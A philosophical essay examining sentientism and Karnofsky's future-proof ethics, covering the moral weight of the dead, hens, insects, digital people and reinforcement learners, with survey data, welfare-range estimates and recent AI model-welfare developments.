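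This reply doesn't assume sentientism in the case of gods. If Pan existed, he could be angry, want things and keep agreements, so he would count morally whether the criterion was sentience, desire, autonomy or reciprocity. People who stopped believing in him would stop counting him under any of these criteria.

The dead are harder to dismiss, because Branwen is right that their neglect isn't merely a correction of the facts. Feeding tubes depended on a belief that the dead could still be hungry, which a sentientist can call false. But everyone agrees that the woman who wrote a will existed and wanted her house to go to a charity. One can say that ignoring her will can't wrong her only by adding a further claim, such as that nothing can be good or bad for people after they stop feeling. Sentientism alone doesn't imply that claim, because she was sentient when she formed the wish. Hedonism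 would imply it, but Karnofsky leans toward measuring well-being by informed wants, and some of her wants were about what happened after her death.

A similar distinction applies to sacred places. People who protected a grove only for the spirit they believed lived there lost their reason to protect it when they stopped believing in the spirit. But if they valued the grove for its own sake, excluding it because it feels nothing assumes that feeling is what counts.

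Branwen also asks what animals have gained from the supposed widening, now that few people hold snakes sacred and factory farms have replaced older ways of keeping livestock. *the moral circle is not a circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes how much people care about a being from how they treat it. By that distinction, factory farming probably didn't narrow the circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. This supports the claim that concern hasn't shrunk, but it also implies that the widening had not reached these animals when industrial farming began.

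Branwen also asks why, if we can predict what moral progress is coming, we haven't made it already. Karnofsky's account of moral error suggests that people may see that a practice is wrong but keep it because it benefits them. Branwen gives the example of Thomas Jefferson, who surely saw that slavery was coming to an end but went on owning slaves.

### The record of the utilitarians

Karnofsky finds modest support for his approach in the record of the early utilitarians. Around 1785 Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a hanging offence in England. The essay was not published until 1978. He also opposed slavery, and compared the treatment of animals to it in the passage where he asks whether animals can suffer. In 1867 John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian of the next generation, proposed in Parliament that women be given the vote.

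The record is more mixed than this list suggests. In his passage on animals, Bentham also defends eating them, arguing that they don't dread the future and that a butcher can kill them less painfully than nature would. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and utilitarian, attacked Mill's defence of liberty and of equality for women in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Stephen is much less famous than Mill, and this difference may bias our view of the record. If we remember only the utilitarians whose causes won, they will seem to have been ahead of their time whether or not their theory helped them.

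Some people who reasoned from other moral principles were also ahead of their time. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, appealing to the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women should have education and rights because they are capable of reason. A fair comparison would count how often each theory's followers were right, including those now forgotten.

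Even a good result in that comparison would be little evidence for sentientism in particular. Slaves, women and gay men are all human, so a theory that counts every human being implies the same conclusions about them as sentientism does. Of the causes Bentham supported, the two theories differ only on the protection of animals, and people still disagree about whether he was right about that.

### What surveys find

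Opinion polls suggest that concern for animals has grown in some respects. In a 2015 Gallup poll of about a thousand US adults, 32% said that animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, up from 25% in 2008. But the share of Americans who told Gallup they were vegetarian was 6% in 1999 and 4% in 2023. The rise in support for animal rights spans only seven years, a very short time on the scale of Schwitzgebel's test, and a random walk with momentum would produce many rises like it.

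In two studies with 622 participants, Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when humans and animals were both in danger. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn from their society to put humans far above animals. That fits Karnofsky's suspicion of intuitions absorbed from peers, but a learned view can still be true, as many things children learn from adults are.

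Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) surveyed a total of 3,500 US adults about AI in 2021 and 2023. Moral concern for AI rose between the two years. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI, so many people who would worry about such beings would also prefer that no one create them. Because the question about rights stipulated that the AI was sentient, the answers can't show whether respondents would refuse rights to a system that had goals but no feelings.

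Moral concern may also depend on circumstances that can get worse. Kelly Kirkland and colleagues (2023) compared people in 36 countries and found smaller moral circles where people trusted each other less and saw more economic inequality. Their comparison can't establish causation, but it doesn't support the idea that the circle only ever widens.

### Exclusions that suit us

The most useful evidence from history is about how people came to exclude others, and it matters even if values have otherwise drifted at random. Karnofsky says that believing in one's own superiority is convenient. Convenient beliefs deserve extra scrutiny because people have a reason to hold them whether or not they are true. The belief that a hen's suffering doesn't count deserves the same scrutiny because it makes meat and eggs cheaper.

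The fact that an exclusion benefits the people who make it is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove the exclusion wrong. People saved money when they stopped sacrificing cattle to Zeus, and they were right to stop. Sentientism's own exclusions are open to the same suspicion. Heirs gain if the wishes of the dead don't count, and the owner of a program that pursues goals without feeling anything gains if only feeling matters. Sentientists therefore have good historical grounds to demand a better reason for excluding hens than that people have always done so, and defenders of the dead or of unfeeling agents have grounds to demand the same of sentientists.

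## What sentientism implies for animals and digital minds

For someone who accepts both sentientism and thin utilitarianism, a benefit to a million sentient beings is exactly a million times as good as the same benefit to one. On this view, if a group is large enough and easy enough to help, its interests outweigh everything else. Karnofsky calls such a group a "utility legion." The name adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster," a single being that gains so much from whatever it gets that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Karnofsky thinks utility monsters matter mostly in theory, but that the biggest practical disputes about utilitarianism involve utility legions. His examples include people who need bednets, animals on factory farms, and everyone who might live in the future.

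### Chickens and insects

Suppose a chicken's interests count for 1% as much as a human's. Then helping 100 chickens is as good as giving one human a comparable benefit. If the same money could help either one human or more than 100 chickens, the chickens take priority. That priority would last until the money ran out, because farms in the United States alone raise billions of animals in terrible conditions. Avoiding this conclusion requires setting the weight below 1% or showing that the money helps fewer chickens.

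Karnofsky put numbers on the comparison in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. He estimated that campaigns to make food companies give up eggs from caged hens spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. He guessed that each hen gained two years of life that were 25% better, so a dollar bought the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life. If a year of a hen's life counted as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. The advantage shrinks in proportion to the hen's ethical weight:

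| Ethical weight of a hen (human = 1) | Hens that must benefit to match one human | Advantage of the campaigns on the 2016 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 times |
| 0.33 | 3 | 3,300 times |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 times |
| 0.002 | 500 | 20 times |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | None |

The 25% was only a guess, and campaigns may get harder once the most willing companies have agreed. But even if the estimate were 50 times too high, the comparison would still favor the hens at a weight of 1%.

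The reasoning goes much further with insects, because there are about ten quintillion (10¹⁹) of them, 100 million to 1 billion times the number of animals on factory farms. Karnofsky describes, but does not endorse, an argument that insects could dominate ethics even if they probably don't count morally. On this argument, if the chance that they count is one in a million, their number is divided by a million, and they still matter 100 to 1,000 times as much in total as all farmed animals.

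The insect example assumes that insects, if they feel anything, feel as intensely as hens. If they feel a thousandth as much, their total falls to between 10% and 100% of the farmed animals' total. The example also assumes that insects are equally easy to help. The chicken example compares what a dollar can buy, but the insect example compares only populations, and nobody knows how to improve the lives of a quadrillion wild insects. The one-in-a-million figure was also chosen rather than measured, and choosing one in a billion would make the total a thousand times smaller.

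Eric Schwitzgebel's *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) considers creating happy insects rather than helping wild ones. Its "yayflies", borrowed from a novel by Ned Beauman, are gnats engineered to feel intense joy for the few hours of their adult lives. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that yayflies are sentient, that a sentient one would have a millionth of the pleasure in a whole human life, and that keeping one human alive costs as much as producing 100 million yayflies a day. Over 100,000 days, a generous human lifespan, the flies' expected pleasure is 0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 times that of a human life. (Schwitzgebel miscalculates this as 1,000.) A utilitarian who counts beings that don't exist yet should therefore produce the flies rather than keep the human alive. Schwitzgebel invites readers who find this wrong to consider that classical utilitarianism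 may be mistaken.

### How to set the weights

Karnofsky gives two different accounts of ethical weights. In the opening essay, he says the key question in weighing a being's interests is how sentient it is. But when he discusses Harsanyi's theorem, he doubts that anyone has a satisfactory unit for comparing different beings, and he leans toward weights that seem fair to the person choosing them and can reflect that person's values. He writes that someone might weigh animals less than humans simply because they value animals' interests less.

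His doubt comes from the mathematics of utility. A utility scale ranks outcomes and gambles for one being, and multiplying every number on it by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose Policy A gives a farmer 10 units and a hen 20, while Policy B gives the farmer 25 and the hen 10. Policy B has the higher total, 35 to 30. Multiplying the hen's numbers by ten doesn't change what is good for the hen, but it gives Policy A the higher total, 210 to 125. So the theorem requires an exchange rate between the two scales, which can't be worked out from the hen's preferences alone.

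Hedonists can compare the well-being of different species by amounts of pleasure and pain. If a hen feels less intensely than a human, its feelings already add less to the total, so both can be given a weight of 1. Giving the hen a lower weight as well would count its weaker feelings twice. Karnofsky can't use this method because he leans toward measuring well-being by informed wants. Knowing how intensely a hen can feel doesn't tell him how to compare what it wants with what a human wants.

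The two accounts can lead a donor to opposite decisions about chickens. If moral weight depends on sentience, the donor has to accept whatever weight the evidence suggests, whether that is 0.33 or 0.002. If it can depend on the donor's values, someone who cares little about chickens can choose 0.00001 and buy bednets instead. Karnofsky thinks there are limits to how low an other-centered person can set the weight of a being that matters at all, but he doesn't say what they are. A slave owner could have used the same reasoning to give his slaves' interests less weight. Tying weight to sentience rules out that reasoning, so it fits the aim of future-proof ethics better, though it is harder to apply.

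### What animals can feel

For evidence, Karnofsky refers readers to a 2017 report that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser found no theory of consciousness good enough to settle which animals are conscious, so he compared species on many features that might indicate consciousness, such as brain structure and responses to injury, and used his judgment to estimate probabilities. He put the chance that chickens have a kind of consciousness he would care about morally at roughly 80%, and the chance for rainbow trout at about 70%. These probabilities don't measure how strongly a chicken feels.

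In a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, the research group Rethink Priorities tried to estimate animals' "welfare ranges" and published its results in 2023. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst it can feel, relative to a human's. The team scored 11 kinds of animal on about 90 traits, used several models of how these traits might affect the intensity of feeling, and adjusted for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The median estimate for chickens was 0.33, with a 90% range from 0.002 to 0.87. For black soldier flies, the median was 0.013. If those flies were typical of insects, the combined welfare range of all insects would be millions of times that of farmed animals, even after the adjustment for doubt about their sentience.

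These estimates rest on assumptions that Karnofsky needn't accept, including hedonism. Some of the models also rely on the assumption that an animal with more of the relevant traits can feel more intensely. That may be wrong, because an animal that can't distract itself or understand that pain will end might suffer more than a cleverer one.

Since 2017 the evidence has grown most for insects. In *Ethics for a large sentient world*, Birch (2026), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, concludes that there is a realistic possibility that insects feel pain. He describes experiments in which bees groomed an antenna that researchers had touched with a hot probe, and avoided standing on a heat pad unless it was the only way to reach especially good food. Other researchers gave fruit flies receptors for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. After tasting it, the flies ran about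 and pulled at their mouthparts, and flies given only food containing capsaicin starved. Scientists used to doubt that insects feel pain because some insects go on eating or mating after losing their abdomens. Birch answers that a dying animal may not show signs of pain that a healthier one would show after a milder injury. In the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), scientists and philosophers took a similar view of consciousness in insects, and said that there was strong scientific support for consciousness in birds and mammals.

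In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) are less sure how much these trade-offs show. They point out that a chess program can weigh the loss of a bishop against a stronger position without feeling anything, and that people constantly adjust their balance while standing without being aware of it. Birch also relies on the fact that all adult insects have a brain region called the central complex, but some leading theories hold that consciousness depends on how parts of the brain are connected, not on whether a particular region is present. The case for insects, unlike the case for chickens, depends on this dispute unless one accepts that a tiny probability of sentience is enough.

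### How Open Philanthropy spent the money

Karnofsky's utilitarian side would spend a whole budget on a cause like this. In his dialogue with himself, he imagines $1 billion that could either prevent children's deaths from malaria at $2,000 each or give American students a much better education at $15,000 each. The utilitarian would spend all of it on malaria, because preventing a death does more good, costs less, and would still cost $2,000 however much one spends. His opponent would rather divide the money to spread the risk. The utilitarian replies that spreading risk protects the donor's feelings, since a child has the same chance of getting help either way.

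Applied to the 2016 figures, the same reasoning implied that the malaria money should go to helping hens instead. Open Philanthropy began funding farm animal welfare on a large scale, including cage-free campaigns, but it kept funding human health and other causes. Karnofsky defended this as "worldview diversification", which means dividing money among several moral and factual outlooks that all seem plausible. One outlook might give chickens substantial weight and another none, so the budget works like the moral parliament he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

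### Digital people

Karnofsky includes two kinds of software beings under sentientism, and the case for counting them is very different from the case for counting animals. No one has created a digital person yet, but he argued in a 2021 post that a sufficiently accurate digital copy of a human would be conscious for the same reasons humans are.

Karnofsky imagines replacing one of his neurons with an electronic device that receives the same signals and sends the same responses. His behaviour wouldn't change, and he wouldn't notice any difference. He then imagines replacing the other neurons one by one until his whole brain is electronic. If he noticed his experience fading, he could say so, but the set-up rules out any such change in behaviour. He finds it hard to believe that all his experience could disappear without his noticing.

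Critics can reply that the argument shows only that he would go on saying he was conscious. Integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on physical cause and effect within a system, implies that an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would have almost no consciousness. Still, if the argument works for consciousness, it should also work for pleasure and pain, since the copy would preserve whatever produces them in a brain. The argument offers little support for the view that today's chatbots are conscious, because they aren't copies of anyone's neurons.

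Digital people could quickly become a utility legion, because a computer can copy a program and run it faster than a brain works. Adrià Moret worries about what would happen to such minds if a superintelligent AI served only human wishes. His paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* criticises "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI the goals that humans would agree on if they knew more and had longer to think. An AI that served only what men would want after long reflection might treat women well, but no one would think it fair to make women's interests depend on that. Moret thinks the same about animals and digital minds. He warns that an AI might run simulations that contain suffering minds, or create subprograms that suffer because suffering helps to control their behaviour. He would include the interests of all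 sentient beings in the AI's goals from the start. His objection also applies to Karnofsky's method of asking what we would approve of after reflection, if only humans do the reflecting.

### Programs trained by reward

Reinforcement learners already exist. These programs try out actions, and a piece of code scores the results with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. The program need not feel anything when its actions are scored, although the word "reward" suggests something pleasant.

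One reason to doubt that positive rewards are felt as pleasure and negative ones as pain is that the numbers are partly arbitrary. In a task that never ends, programmers can add 100 to every reward without changing which behaviour is best, because every option gains equally. A program with rewards between −10 and 0 can therefore learn to do the same things as one with rewards between 90 and 100. If rewards were felt this way, the first program would be miserable and the second blissful, although their rewards differed only by a constant. In many systems, the program also never receives the reward as an input. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the program from outside, and the rewards usually stop when training ends.

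Some dopamine cells in the brain fire in a pattern that resembles the error signals in these algorithms. But neuroscientists have found that dopamine has more to do with wanting things than with enjoying them, so even in animals a learning signal is not the same as pleasure. Reinforcement learners might still feel something, but evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as an architecture that matches a good theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Birch would treat AI systems as "sentience candidates", for which people should consider precautions, if they have the features that such theories link to consciousness.

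Recent research has not settled whether any AI system is sentient. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported inserting the internal pattern for a concept into the company's Claude models and asking whether they detected anything. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that it has a limited ability to monitor its own states, but it might have that ability without feeling anything. In January 2026 a Rethink Priorities team combined many theories of consciousness in one model and found that the evidence weighed against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively.

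AI companies have responded differently to the possibility of sentient AI. Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025, started a research programme on model welfare that April, and in August let some models end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models. In June 2025 Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying it had an inner life. That August Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. His advice would reduce false impressions of sentience, but it wouldn't help anyone tell whether a system that seemed unfeeling was suffering.

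### Whether humans would still come first

In an essay circulated as a draft from August 2025, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that principles like these could drastically lower the priority of human interests. Suppose we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. Ten quintillion insects would then count as much as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the world's population. Another principle has a similar result for AI. If beings that can consciously deliberate at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems soon can, humans may become a minority among those with the strongest claims. One of the two philosophers is tempted to accept that humans deserve less priority than they get, while the other would sooner reject or qualify the principles.

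Their essay criticises recent books by Birch, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and the anthropologist Webb Keane, not Karnofsky, but its argument about insects applies directly to his idea of weighing beings by the extent of their sentience. They complain that Birch and Sebo don't accept the conclusions that follow from their premises. Birch, for example, would let panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate, and such a panel would never vote to raze London to save the insects that die there. But if insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, a panel that represented each species in proportion to its total expected sentience would have about a hundred members for insects for every one for humans.

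Sebo (2023) partly anticipated the problem in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*. He accepts in principle that a vast population of happy insects could be better than a smaller one of happy humans. But he argues that humans should look after themselves for now, because wild insects may suffer more than they enjoy, and perhaps only humans could change that. He also favours policies that help humans and other beings together, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this makes human priority temporary. Sebo thinks humans might have a duty to devote most of their resources to other beings once they can.

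Birch avoids the problem more thoroughly, by not adding up interests. He develops an idea that Gandhi set out in 1926, after a mill owner asked whether he could kill about 60 stray dogs, some of them rabid. Gandhi said yes. In Birch's version, every sentient being has a right not to be harmed, but a duty to care for particular people or animals can override that right when there is no peaceful alternative. A parent can therefore protect a child with an insecticide-treated net even if a million mosquitoes die, because "numbers have no role" in the decision. The mosquitoes are still moral patients, but their interests can't add up to outweigh the child's, as those of a utility legion would.

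The philosopher Angie Pepper objected that such a view might let someone kill a million children to save their own. Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, answers that people committed to nonviolence would almost never run out of peaceful ways to deal with other humans. He largely concedes a different criticism, that under this view duties of care don't extend much beyond people one knows. This makes the view hard for a foundation to use. Birch thinks Gandhi would have told people to join a poor community and work there instead of sending aid across the world.

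Karnofsky keeps the arithmetic but uses it mainly for optional good acts such as donating. That limit protects humans from a donor who would harm them for the sake of hens or insects, but not a child who gets malaria because the donor spent the bednet money on hens. Open Philanthropy kept funding bednets because Karnofsky was willing to divide its money among several moral views, including some that give hens no weight.
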